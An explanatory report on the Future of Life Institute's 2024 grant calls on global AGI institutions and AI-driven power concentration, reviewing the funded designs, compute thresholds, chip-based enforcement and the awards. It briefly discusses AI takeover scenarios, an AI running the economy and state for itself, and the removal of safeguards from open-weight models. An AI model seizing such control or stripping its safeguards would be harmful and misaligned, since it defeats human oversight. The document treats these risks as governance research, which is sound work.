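# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 grant calls on global AI institutions and AI-driven power concentration

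## What did the two calls ask for, and why did FLI issue them?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It lobbies governments, campaigns in public and funds researchers and other organisations. In 2024 it opened two calls for proposals about who should control advanced AI. In the first (the institutions call), FLI paid six researchers $15,000 each to design global institutions for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the second (the power call), it offered up to $4 million for work against AI-driven power concentration, meaning the gathering of resources, information or political authority in very few hands. It made 13 awards under the second call, for work ranging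 from technical projects to investigative journalism.

Both calls came from FLI's Futures program, which started in 2023 and looks for the good outcomes technology could bring and the institutions they would need. Emilia Javorsky, the physician and scientist who directs the program, compares its work to the green side of FLI's old logo, a tree whose other side was dead.

FLI can fund these calls without raising much money. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* lists spending of about $17.4 million, including $8.45 million in grants, against income of about $85,000. The endowment covered the rest. FLI owes this financial security to a large, unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institutions call came to $90,000, or about 1% of the year's grant spending, while the power call's $4 million ceiling equalled nearly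 half of it.

### Terms and dates

Jones (2024) announced the institutions call in *Realising Aspirational Futures*, together with a call for papers on how AI affects the UN's development goals. The grant-listing site Granted AI carries the full text. FLI's page *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* gives the terms of the power call.

| | Institutions call | Power call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 14 February 2024 | By 11 July 2024 |
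| Deadlines | 1 April 2024 for proposals, 13 September for finished papers | Rolling, with reviews from 30 July and 31 October 2024 |
| Money | One payment of $15,000 per researcher, to spend freely | $1–4 million in total; $100,000–500,000 expected per project, for up to three years |
| Who could apply | Researchers in any country with a non-profit to receive the money | Academics, civil society groups and other non-profits in any country |
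| Cap on institutional overhead | 15% | 15% |
| Review | External, confidential peer review | The same, then a panel to rank proposals and adjust budgets |
| Criteria | Track record, originality, value for understanding the coordination problems around AGI risk, coverage of the range of those risks | Relevance and expected impact |

Sources give different dates for the power call's second round. The table follows FLI's page, which gives 31 October. Northwestern University's notice, *Future of Life Institute's "How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration"*, and FLI's launch newsletter, *New $4 million grants program!*, both give 15 September. FLI most likely pushed the round back by about six weeks and then updated its page. It may have done the same with the institutions call, since a copy on another listing site, fundsforNGOs, gives a deadline of 1 March.

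The institutions call was small. The Future of Life Institute's press release on the winners, *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* (2024), reports 130 entrants from 39 countries for the two February calls combined. According to the annual report, more than 100 of the submissions were for the development-goals track, so at most about thirty entrants could have competed for the six institution grants. FLI planned to tell winners in the second half of May and wanted finished papers by mid-September.

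### Zero, one or several AGI projects

FLI built the institutions call around the idea of a stable world, where careful risk assessment, rather than competition between companies, sets the pace of AI development. FLI thought such a world might contain no AGI projects, a single global one, or several, and it pushed applicants to choose. It also accepted mechanisms that would work with any number of projects, but recommended that those applicants still consider which future suited their mechanism best.

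Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, makes the case for zero. He argues that nobody should build AGI if nobody can make it safe, loyal and beneficial. The burden of proof lies with the builder, so a project's models should not run until there is a way to prove that the project will not take control from humanity or cause a catastrophe. Aguirre (2023) had gone further than the call in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposing hard limits on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). He put the danger line near 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run, about what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Developers passed that level long ago.

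His argument about a single AGI is the more interesting one, because it grants the optimists nearly everything they could want. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose someone builds an AGI that understands its operators perfectly, does what they intend and leaves them in charge. Suppose too that it is the only one, well ahead of any competitor.
2. Its operators now hold far more power than the existing powers can be comfortable with. Aguirre has in mind Beijing looking at Washington, but also Washington looking at OpenAI.
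3. Outsiders cannot be sure that the system really is under control. They will see a threat to their position, and perhaps to their survival.
4. Some of them are well-armed states. They will try to obtain the system or, failing that, to destroy it.
5. What follows is a ruined world, or obedient AGIs in the hands of several hostile parties, or one group that has subdued the others.
6. A single AGI is therefore stable only if the great powers build it together, or if a new global institution takes control of it as soon as it exists. The world has no such institution.

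FLI adopted almost all of this argument and issued the call because of the sixth step. It added that people assume trustworthy global governance of AGI is impossible partly because nobody has clearly described how it could work.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union spied, built its own bomb and did not attack. That fits Aguirre's view that rivals would rather obtain the technology than destroy it, and it suggests that a lone AGI might be more likely to lead to several AGIs than to war. But unlike a bomb, an AGI could help its owner build a better one, so a rival who waited might never catch up. The fear of attack is strongest when a lead compounds and outsiders can see that it does.

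The sixth step also has a gap. A state with no real say in a global institution has the same reason to fear that institution's AGI as a rival's. For the institution to work, every state strong enough to wreck it has to prefer that it exists. Most of the hard questions FLI put to applicants, in the text that Granted AI reproduces, are ultimately about whether anyone can meet that condition.

FLI asked how the institution would keep out special interests, spies and geopolitical blocs, and what would stop authoritarian control. It also asked how to divide power between an assembly of states, the managers and the scientists, whether decisions should need a simple majority or a larger one, and whether Vanuatu's vote should count as much as Japan's. On verification, FLI wanted to know how anyone would catch a country that was secretly building AGI, how much surveillance that would take, and what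 the penalties would be. On benefits, it asked whether they should go to all of humanity or only to the treaty's signatories, and whether the same rule should apply to new knowledge as to money. It wanted a test for which discoveries private firms may develop and which belong to everyone, and gave a radical intervention in the climate as an example. Finally, it asked whose values such an institution would enshrine and what could persuade major states to give up that much sovereignty.

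FLI said less about a world with several AGIs. It wrote that similar dangers arise there and that somebody has to maintain a delicate balance of power. Aguirre's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that competitors will hand more and more decisions to their AI systems because whoever holds back loses, and that human control therefore cannot last alongside competition. By that reasoning, a world of several AGIs is unstable, so FLI was inviting people to defend a future that its own executive director had argued against. This seems to its credit, since a call with only one acceptable answer would have taught FLI very little.

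All three futures depend on what counts as AGI, which FLI's texts define differently. In the announcement, Jones defined it as a system that outperforms human experts in non-physical tasks across many domains, including learning new skills. In the full call, FLI used what Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defines as artificial *super*intelligence, a system that outperforms 100% of humans at a wide range of such tasks. The copy on fundsforNGOs includes the scale behind this definition, on which an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults and only a "superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms everyone. A lab whose model beat most specialists but not the best of them could therefore violate a ban that used the first definition but not one that used the second. This difference mattered little in 2024. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, contrasts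 the chatbots of that year with AI that now proves the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone drafting a ban today would have to choose a definition first.

### Three kinds of power, three ways to lose it

In the power call, FLI predicted that AI development would concentrate power in very few organisations, companies and individuals, and that this would be disastrous for everyone. It distinguished three forms of power: ownership of a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, or at least the ability to exploit them; control over what people see and hear, through the media or the algorithms that filter what reaches them; and political authority. Historically, the powerful have held some mix of these, and FLI feared that AI would let one group secure all three at once and keep them permanently.

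It described three bad outcomes. In the first, a government uses AI for surveillance and for manipulating public debate until democracy stops working. In the second, AI companies grow into monopolies more powerful than elected governments, and populations depend on them without any guarantee of sharing in the gains. In the third, no human is in charge, because an AI that can run much of the economy and the state for its owners could also run them for itself.

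Javorsky explained her reasoning in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, which FLI released on 11 July 2024. She argues that workers have always had some leverage because companies needed them, but a company that can replace people with chips owns its workforce outright. She also expects the first two endings to blur together, since a technology company could run a surveillance system that crosses borders more easily than any government's. She thinks that even without AGI, the systems of 2024 were enough to put most people on a path to losing their say over the future. She blames a handful of companies racing to build very large general-purpose models. She worries much less about narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would like to see many competing firms build more of them.

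Because of that point about AGI, the case for the power call is stronger than the case for the institutions call, since it holds even if AGI never arrives. But it is also much vaguer. FLI gave no measure of concentration and no level at which concentration becomes irreversible, although irreversibility is what would make it a catastrophe rather than an old complaint about big companies. Javorsky's argument for urgency has the same weakness. She says people should act now because they have more leverage than they will have later. That follows if power keeps concentrating and does not disperse again, but this is the claim in dispute.

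The list of topics on the call's page was long and deliberately open. It included:

- "public AI", which people or governments would develop outside the usual corporate model
- AI assistants loyal to their users
- ways to decentralise the governance of AI without spreading dangerous systems
- redistribution of income in a world where labour has lost its value
- new methods for finding out what the public wants
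- legal remedies against abuses of power by AI companies
- ways to get small pilot projects to a size where they matter.

Javorsky was keen on the assistants, which in her version would owe their users something like the fiduciary duty a lawyer owes a client. Nobody can tell whether a company's assistant recommends something for the customer's benefit or the company's, so someone independent has to build the alternative. She was just as interested in scale, and said the field has plenty of prototypes but no marketing departments.

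FLI also discouraged projects that dismissed the rapid growth in AI's abilities, the need for safety or how easily users can remove a model's guardrails. It had little interest in existing remedies for power concentration unless they addressed something specific to AI, which is somewhat at odds with the interview, where the first remedies Javorsky named were antitrust law and strict liability. It ruled out schemes that would give power to AI systems, even decentralised ones. It did not want proposals that treated "democratization" as simply giving more people access to AI.

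### Would open models do the job?

That last exclusion was aimed at a popular proposal for solving the whole problem by publishing the models. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and the developer can no longer decide who uses it.

FLI called the truth about open source "more nuanced". It pointed out that most core technology products already have open-source alternatives, yet the big technology companies still became enormously powerful. The benefits of openness also tend to go to whoever has the most resources. Javorsky called open source helpful but not sufficient, and warned against "power washing", by which she meant treating it as a cure when it is not one. She argued that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so small actors could not take part and large firms would always keep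 an edge. She also questioned companies' motives for releasing models. Meta, then the most prominent company doing so, earned its money from Facebook and Instagram. Free models gave it unpaid research from outside developers and undercut rivals whose business was selling AI. She did see one large benefit for academics who study AI safety, who need capable models they can examine and experiment on.

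The best case for open release, which is partly political, has grown stronger since. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution that controls access to the frontier starts to see itself as the technology's governor, and that its leaders' good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. Buterin, whose money endowed FLI, has also moved in this direction. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he sympathizes with open-weight labs because the alternative leaves whole countries dependent on a few firms.

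The other part, a technical one, is that open models have stayed close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Javorsky was right that the leading firms would keep an edge, but three to seven months is a weak basis for a monopoly, at least over models the public can already buy.

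There are reasons to discount this. Raschka's comparison leaves out whatever the labs keep for their own use. Serving a downloaded model to millions of people still requires expensive hardware, which belongs largely to the companies FLI was worried about. The supply of open models also depends on a few large developers, who can stop releasing them at any time. Javorsky made this point about Meta, and it also applies to Amazon. A small gap is also bad for safety if the models are dangerous because, as Aguirre notes, anyone with full access to the weights can train the safeguards away.

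Of FLI's three bad endings, open release does most to prevent corporate monopoly, because a free rival model three months behind limits what a company can charge and whom it can refuse. It does little to prevent a surveillance state, since a secret police force can download the same model as everyone else. It may make the ending with no human in charge more likely, because nobody can recall a model once it is out. FLI's claim that openness is insufficient therefore stands, but its suggestion that open release mainly makes some companies less dependent on others is out of date.

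### One AGI is a concentration of power

In February 2024, FLI invited designs for a single global AGI project, which would concentrate power about as much as possible. Yet by July it was offering millions of dollars to people who would fight power concentration. Its newsletter that summer covered both the new program and the winning institution designs, including a "CERN for AI" that would bring frontier research together in a single international laboratory.

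In the institutions call, FLI asked applicants, among other things, how power can be centralised without corruption and how an institution with an AGI could be kept in check and accountable to the whole globe. FLI did not offer an answer itself.

Javorsky's interview suggests one way to reconcile the two calls. She objects to a private actor choosing humanity's future with no outside checks. If the lack of checks matters more to her than the number of people in control, a public institution that answers to many states could be acceptable, and she speaks well of national AI projects modeled on the Manhattan Project or the national laboratories. But some of her other arguments count against any such institution. She reminds listeners that even Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, the best little hobbit in the world, cannot throw the ring into the fire. She also says, as a biologist, that monocultures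 die, and a single AGI for the whole planet could hardly avoid becoming one.

People who favour a joint project accept this as a drawback. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares such a project with regulated private companies. An international project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned AI, and more government involvement could improve security. The disadvantages are less innovation and the "concentration and abuse of power". The essay tentatively favours an international project, but not one led by the UN. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

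Choosing zero or several AGIs does not remove the tension either. A ban on AGI needs inspectors with the authority to look inside the world's data centres, which is itself a considerable power. It would also leave today's systems running, and Javorsky says those are enough to concentrate power without AGI. Aguirre thought limits on compute might modestly reduce the biggest firms' lead. Several AGIs would suit the power call best, since FLI listed safe decentralisation among its topics, but Aguirre considers that future unstable.

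In November 2026, Buterin made the same argument about AI companies instead of states. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open the option of safety-minded labs building dangerous AI first and using their lead to make it safe. According to EconoTimes' summary, Buterin said that if several labs follow that plan, they end up racing each other, and each begins to treat the others' progress as a threat. He suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the full set. This at least partly answers FLI's 2024 question about how a global AGI organisation should be physically distributed, since it would make the model harder for any one government to seize. It doesn't settle who decides what the model is for, or whether a country like Vanuatu gets a vote.

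## What institutions did the six funded researchers design?

Of the 130 entrants to FLI's two February calls, sixteen won grants, ten for papers on the UN's development goals and six for institution designs. The Future of Life Institute's announcement gives a line to each design:

- Joel Christoph (European University Institute): an organisation to regulate and monitor AGI development
- Haydn Belfield (University of Cambridge): an inspection agency, plus a "CERN for AI"
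- Justin Bullock (University of Washington): a global agency to manage AGI projects
- José Villalobos Ruiz (Institute for Law & AI): a treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from what people intend
- Katharina Zuegel (Forum on Information and Democracy): a "Fair Trade AI" mechanism to keep AGI ethical and trustworthy
- Joshua Tan (Metagov and University of Oxford): a network of publicly funded laboratories for safe AGI.

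FLI's program page, which Granted AI reproduces, lists four papers as "a selection of results", none of them by Zuegel or Tan. If Zuegel's mechanism resembles fair trade in coffee, it would rely on buyers who prefer certified products and would not need a treaty, which would suit a world with several AGI projects. Tan's network sounds more like several projects than one, although public laboratories could also share a single model.

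### A UN organisation with a moratorium

Christoph (2024) offers the most complete design in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*. The IAIGO would operate under the United Nations, stop any AGI development it had not authorised, coordinate a joint research program, and oversee how AGI is deployed and who benefits from it.

States, companies and civil society groups would all have seats in a General Assembly, which sets strategy, approves budgets and elects an Executive Council. The Council runs the organisation and enforces its rules. A Scientific Advisory Board approves research projects, and an Ethics and Equity Commission drafts plans for sharing the benefits. Votes in the Assembly are unequal:

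| Member | Base votes | Additional votes |
|---|---|---|
| States with advanced AI | 100 each | In proportion to technological contribution |
| Second tier of states | 50 each | Weighted by population |
| Third tier of states | 25 each | None |
| Companies and civil society | 200 between them | None |

The weighted voting answers FLI's question about Vanuatu and Japan, since Japan would start with two or four times as many votes as Vanuatu. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all weighted votes, and no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the total.

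That cap is Christoph's main protection against domination, but it doesn't work as written. Any majority is a coalition with more than 40% of the votes, so taken literally, the cap would prevent the Assembly from ever deciding anything. He may mean only standing alliances, but then someone would have to decide which states are allied. Even an alliance limited to 40% could block every critical decision, because blocking one takes just over a third of the votes.

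To check compliance, the organisation would keep a registry of high-performance chips and track their use through cloud providers. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others once a year, and 30% of spot checks and visits would be unannounced. Anyone who built AGI without permission or evaded monitoring would immediately lose access to compute and face fines and possibly prosecution. The restrictions would be lifted only after 24 months of full compliance. Failing to report heavy use of compute would lead to audits, fines and a temporary halt to research, while late paperwork would require only an improvement plan.

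States are harder to punish than companies. Christoph relies on the UN Security Council to act against a state that refuses to comply, which it can do through sanctions or military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. He kept vetoes out of his own Executive Council to avoid gridlock, but the United States and China each have a veto on the Security Council. Enforcement is therefore weakest against the two states most likely to build AGI, since they could block any action against themselves.

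In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputies could together shut down dangerous systems or restrict access to compute worldwide, and the full Council would review the decision within 48 hours. There are good reasons to want somebody who can act that fast, but this would give three people a lot of power.

The paper is milder than the proposal. The proposal on the Future of Life Institute's grant page of the same title (2024) gave the major AI powers guaranteed seats, much like the Security Council's permanent members, and its joint project might have absorbed OpenAI and DeepMind. In the paper, Council members serve three-year terms, at most two in a row, and companies may sell AGI technology that the organisation has certified as safe. Christoph set out to describe a world with one AGI, but a body that reviews proposals from many teams and certifies the results could easily end up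 with several.

### What a compute threshold catches

All of this depends on recognising AGI development when it happens, which Christoph does by counting operations. Monitoring starts with computers that perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the training limit is

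1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

A computer that only just meets the hardware limit gets through that many in a single day.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-2 at about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit is therefore about 40 times the figure for GPT-2 but less than a two-hundredth of the figure for GPT-4, which had been on the market for well over a year when Christoph finished his report. Christoph writes that these specifications distinguish AGI from narrow AI, but by that measure AGI already existed, and his inspectors would have spent their time inspecting chatbots. According to Belfield, the standard emerging among governments was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than a thousand times Christoph's limit.

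A better threshold would only help for a while. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so the threshold has to come down or it will let through increasingly capable systems. Christoph expects this and would let his organisation revise its criteria quickly, but Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only the few largest training runs.

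Both positions make sense. A falling limit follows what a given amount of compute can do, and it eventually applies to small companies and universities. If the limit instead rises to follow whoever is in the lead, a model dangerous enough to inspect this year may be legal to train in private a few years later. Either way, a treaty that sets a numerical limit also needs a quick way to change it, and whoever controls that limit decides who has to ask permission.

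### Chips as leverage

Belfield has the strongest enforcement mechanism of the four papers because he starts from something a handful of countries already control. He assumes that the most capable models will continue to need ever more compute, and says that his scenarios become much less compelling if they don't. His scheme has four parts, each of which supports the next:

1. Governments make companies report their largest training runs, assess the risks beforehand and, eventually, get approval.
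2. An International AI Agency harmonises these rules, inspects data centres and shares the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members sell the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.
4. The United States, its allies and the big technology companies pool their money in one project for frontier training runs. Other Western projects later fold into it.

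A country that breaks the rules loses its supply of chips. Stockpiling doesn't prevent this, because chips become outdated within a few years. The supply chain for advanced chips is also unusually narrow, with one to three manufacturers at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 for each sensitive item in the nuclear trade. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry.

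Inspectors could do much of their work remotely. They could send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip from Europe to China. Hardware on the chips could also limit how many can work together in a cluster, or stop a training run from starting until several parties have approved it. Requiring several approvals would spread control, roughly as Buterin wants to do by splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions.

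Belfield departs furthest from his proposal in the last part of the scheme, the joint project. In the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), this was an international scientific collaboration. In the paper, he concludes that CERN is a poor model because its physics has little military use, which lets rivals work together there. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". His new model is the F-35 fighter jet program, which the United States leads and its allies help pay for. The US government would most likely make the decisions after consulting its allies. Even the inspection agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

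He defends the allied project by comparing it with the realistic alternatives, a project run by a private company or by one national government. He ranks all three on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility.

In the terms of FLI's call, this gives the West one AGI project and leaves China free to run another. Aguirre had argued that a single AGI is stable only if the great powers build it together, and Belfield leaves out China, the power Aguirre had most in mind. Belfield partly addresses this problem by arguing that allies would make it hard for an American president to plan a surprise attack in secret, and that the project could show rivals edited versions of its safety tests. The final phase of his plan is to make agreements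 with adversaries. These measures might well calm a fear of sudden attack, but they do less to reassure a government that fears permanent inferiority. Belfield accepts that a rival who cannot win the race must submit, make a deal or threaten force.

Some newer evidence also casts doubt on chips as leverage. In 2024, Belfield judged that export controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's access to advanced chips. Yet by Raschka's calculation, China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the public frontier. The controls may be keeping China from catching up entirely, but a government whose companies are that close has less reason to accept foreign inspectors in exchange for chips.

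### An agency for an AGI that already exists

In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) imagines a world that has already built a single AGI and put a Global AGI Agency in charge of it. The UN, the IEEE (an engineering association that writes technical standards) and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency. The original proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024), had the United States, the European Union and China leading that coalition together with the big private laboratories. Governments would subsidise projects, evaluate models and develop public uses alongside the commercial ones.

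Most of what is new in Bullock's proposal concerns the design of the AI system itself. He contrasts a "Unitary Agent", a single system that pursues goals, with an "Open Agency", which divides the work among separate components that people can inspect. He argues that an Open Agency would be safer, more transparent and easier to control. It would probably also be easier to govern. Whoever instructs a unitary agent controls the whole system, no matter how many committees oversee them. If separate components propose, criticise and carry out plans, a different body could supervise each component.

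Bullock calls his scenario idealised and lists ten challenges to it, including the centralisation of power, resistance from companies and the limits of democratic accountability. The larger difficulty is that FLI's hardest questions were about getting rivals to give up their own projects, and the scenario starts after they have done so. Of his four core elements, only collaboration among the main AI powers and companies is relevant to this problem, and it would work by including all of them.

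### A treaty in two steps

Villalobos set out to design a ban on misaligned AGI. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), he and his colleague Matthijs Maas argue for a framework convention, a kind of treaty that could include such a ban among many other provisions. They complain that people who propose new AI institutions rarely think about treaty design.

An ordinary treaty settles one issue in detail, whereas a framework convention sets out objectives and broad duties and creates a standing conference of the parties. The parties then negotiate protocols that fill in the details. The broad duties are binding even while they are vague, but states find it easy to sign because vague duties are uncontroversial. Most protocols are open only to members of the parent convention, so a state that stays out may lose its say in the later, more important negotiations.

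States that sign a framework convention may never agree on the details. Villalobos and Maas concede that many such conventions have been ineffective, and they recommend a hybrid that covers AI broadly but imposes specific obligations wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, regulating transport in detail and leaving liability for a protocol.

A ban on misaligned AGI would fit badly into the initial convention because states don't agree on what misalignment is or how to test for it, so it would have to wait for a protocol. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came two years after its parent convention, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate took five years and was never ratified by the United States. The format has a clear advantage for AI, since a protocol is a sensible place for a compute threshold that needs frequent revision. But it is compatible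 with zero, one or several AGI projects, so it leaves open the question FLI most wanted applicants to address.

### Who would join, and how soon?

FLI asked what could persuade major states to give up sovereignty. Christoph offers them leadership posts, early access to shared research and the right to sell certified systems, and suggests that the United States and China might run verification together. These offers are worth most to countries that are behind, since the leader would mostly be getting access to its own research. Belfield offers more to most of the world, which needs chips that members make, and he wins over the United States by letting it decide. China could regain access to chips by accepting the agency's rules, which is more than the export controls gave it.

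To prevent capture, Christoph proposes to rotate auditors every two years, forbid conflicts of interest and set up a watchdog that includes civil society. But he also gives technology companies seats on the Executive Council and expects them to provide a quarter of the initial budget, so the watchdog would have to be very effective. Belfield relies on the allies, who could object to American decisions and withdraw if they were ignored. He admits that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence, which means their threat to withdraw would not be credible. The computers would also be in the United States, which would further weaken the allies' leverage.

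These institutions would take years to set up. Christoph allows five to seven years, starting with up to two for the treaty and then two or three for pilot projects. Full enforcement of the moratorium begins only in the fifth year, which would be around the start of 2031 if negotiations opened today. Belfield says that his institutions may take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. Delay would do less harm to Belfield's plan because its early steps are useful by themselves. Governments can tighten a chip registry or a reporting rule without waiting for a treaty, while much of Christoph's scheme has no force until the major powers ratify one.

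### Objections to an IAEA or a CERN for AI

When the idea of an IAEA for AI first circulated in 2023, critics made three main complaints: states do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons, software is harder to inspect than uranium, and the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that safety tests on each new generation of models will supply the evidence for agreement. He argues that inspectors can find the enormous buildings full of chips needed to train a model, even if the model itself is intangible. He also says that the IAEA is a success by most assessments and that 92% of UN members belong to it.

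That last reply is right about training, but an inspector at the data centre is too late once a developer has published the model's weights. An IAEA for AI would therefore also need a rule about publishing weights. Belfield proposes letting regulators block the release of a risky model, but that only works if every country with a capable laboratory does the same.

A CERN for AI is open to a different objection, that governments would spend years arguing over a prestigious laboratory while companies carried on without binding rules. Belfield's sequence is a good defence because domestic rules come first, and he suggests making the chip agreement a condition for joining the project.

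He is less convincing on the concentration of power. He argues that someone will build advanced AI anyway, and that several democracies sharing information are less likely to abuse it than one company or one government. That seems true, but the allies could only give their views, not vote, and their ability to leave would matter least once the project had succeeded and they needed what it built. Binding votes would answer this objection better, but he thinks the United States would refuse to join a project that had them, for fear of being outvoted.

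### What exists so far

International bodies for AI exist, but they are mostly forums for discussion. By March 2024, a month after FLI opened its call, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had concluded that the search for a single institution "has faded" because the problems and actors were too varied.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas criticize its exceptions for private actors, national security and work done before a system is deployed. Outside states can join only if every party consents. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) also predicts that the exceptions will weaken the treaty, notes that China is absent and says the treaty's value depends on whether countries beyond Europe ratify it.

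The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 and a second for May 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the organisers beforehand not to let the first become two days of scripted national statements, which suggests that the Dialogue is far from being an inspectorate. During the UN's meetings in Geneva that July, the academics Chesterman and Hall (2026) were still calling for an international AI agency.

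A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a "simple framework" with a forum led by the United States. In 2023 he and two co-founders had called for a global agency, an IAEA for superintelligence. His ambitions had shrunk in much the same way as Belfield's.

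## Where did the power-concentration money go, and what did the technical projects set out to build?

The six institution designs cost FLI $90,000. Under its call on power concentration, FLI recommended 13 awards totaling $5,641,029, about 40% more than the $4 million it had advertised.

| Recipient | Amount recommended | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | $1,661,750 | 29.5% |
| Center for AI Safety | $500,000 | 8.9% |
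| Center for Collective Intelligence Design | $460,096 | 8.2% |
| Mila | $446,762 | 7.9% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | $400,000 | 7.1% |
| Project Libertas | $395,600 | 7.0% |
| CalMatters | $350,000 | 6.2% |
| Peace Research and Education Program | $350,000 | 6.2% |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $315,975 | 5.6% |
| Convergence Analysis | $280,000 | 5.0% |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $242,981 | 4.3% |
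| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | $157,565 | 2.8% |
| Formation Research | $80,300 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **$5,641,029** | |

Six of these sums appear on grant pages that FLI published in July 2025 for the OpenMined Foundation, CalMatters, the Peace Research and Education Program, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative and Formation Research. The other seven come from another site's copy of the full list. FLI calls the amounts "recommended" because a donor-advised fund or another partner may make the payment.

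OpenMined's award accounts for the whole overrun, at more than three times the $500,000 top of FLI's expected range. The other twelve awards total $3,979,279, almost exactly the advertised ceiling. Perhaps FLI filled its original budget with those twelve and found extra money for a project it especially liked.

Four recipients proposed mainly technical work: OpenMined, Mila, the Center for AI Safety and Formation Research. Together they account for about 48% of the money. Some of this work may continue into 2028.

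### OpenMined: paying by the question

AI companies train their models on material from millions of sources. Many news organisations, research institutions and websites have responded by suing the companies or restricting access. The Future of Life Institute believes these data owners lack the infrastructure to keep control of their material or get paid for it. Andrew Trask is to lead work on a proof of concept for such infrastructure at OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets people use data without its owners handing it over.

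The system is "federated", which means that the data stays on its owners' computers and the questions travel to it. Owners host their own content, process queries locally, decide who may use the content and receive a payment for each query. For a regional newspaper, one query might go like this:

1. The newspaper keeps its archive on its own server and sets its terms. Any AI company may ask questions at a tenth of a cent each, say, but may not train on the replies.
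2. Someone asks an AI assistant why a nearby town never finished its flood barrier.
3. The assistant's software works out which sources are likely to know, and sends the question to the newspaper and perhaps to a university's water institute.
4. The newspaper's server checks the request against the terms, searches the archive and returns a few relevant passages. The rest of the archive stays where it is.
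5. The assistant writes an answer from the replies, and the newspaper earns its tenth of a cent.

With ordinary training, the company copies the newspaper's archive once and uses it to adjust billions of parameters. Afterwards it is very hard to measure how much the articles contributed to an answer, or to remove their influence from the model. Under the federated system, the newspaper keeps its leverage because it can raise its price or withdraw next month.

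The system could also help AI start-ups that cannot afford to license large archives in advance, by letting them pay as they go. This may affect power concentration more than the newspaper's income does, because high fixed costs favour the biggest firms.

But AI companies might not pay at all. They have already copied much of the public web, and several sources can probably explain the flood barrier, so competition between those sources would push the price towards zero. A newspaper can bargain only over material that is exclusive, recent or private. Even then, at a tenth of a cent per query, it would need 100 million queries a year to earn $100,000. A lot also depends on the courts. If judges let companies train on whatever they can reach, few will pay per query, but if training requires a licence, the federated system could look cheap. A company could also store the replies and gradually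 build its own copy of the useful parts, so the newspaper would need a way to enforce its terms.

The third step creates another problem, since whoever chooses the sources decides which newspapers earn anything. If today's AI companies choose the sources, the system will give them a new kind of power over publishers, much like the power search engines have over websites.

A proof of concept can show that the queries work, but it can't determine the price or who does the routing. FLI's largest award under the call funded another prototype, though Javorsky thought the field already had plenty of them.

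### Mila: a fake town for testing propaganda

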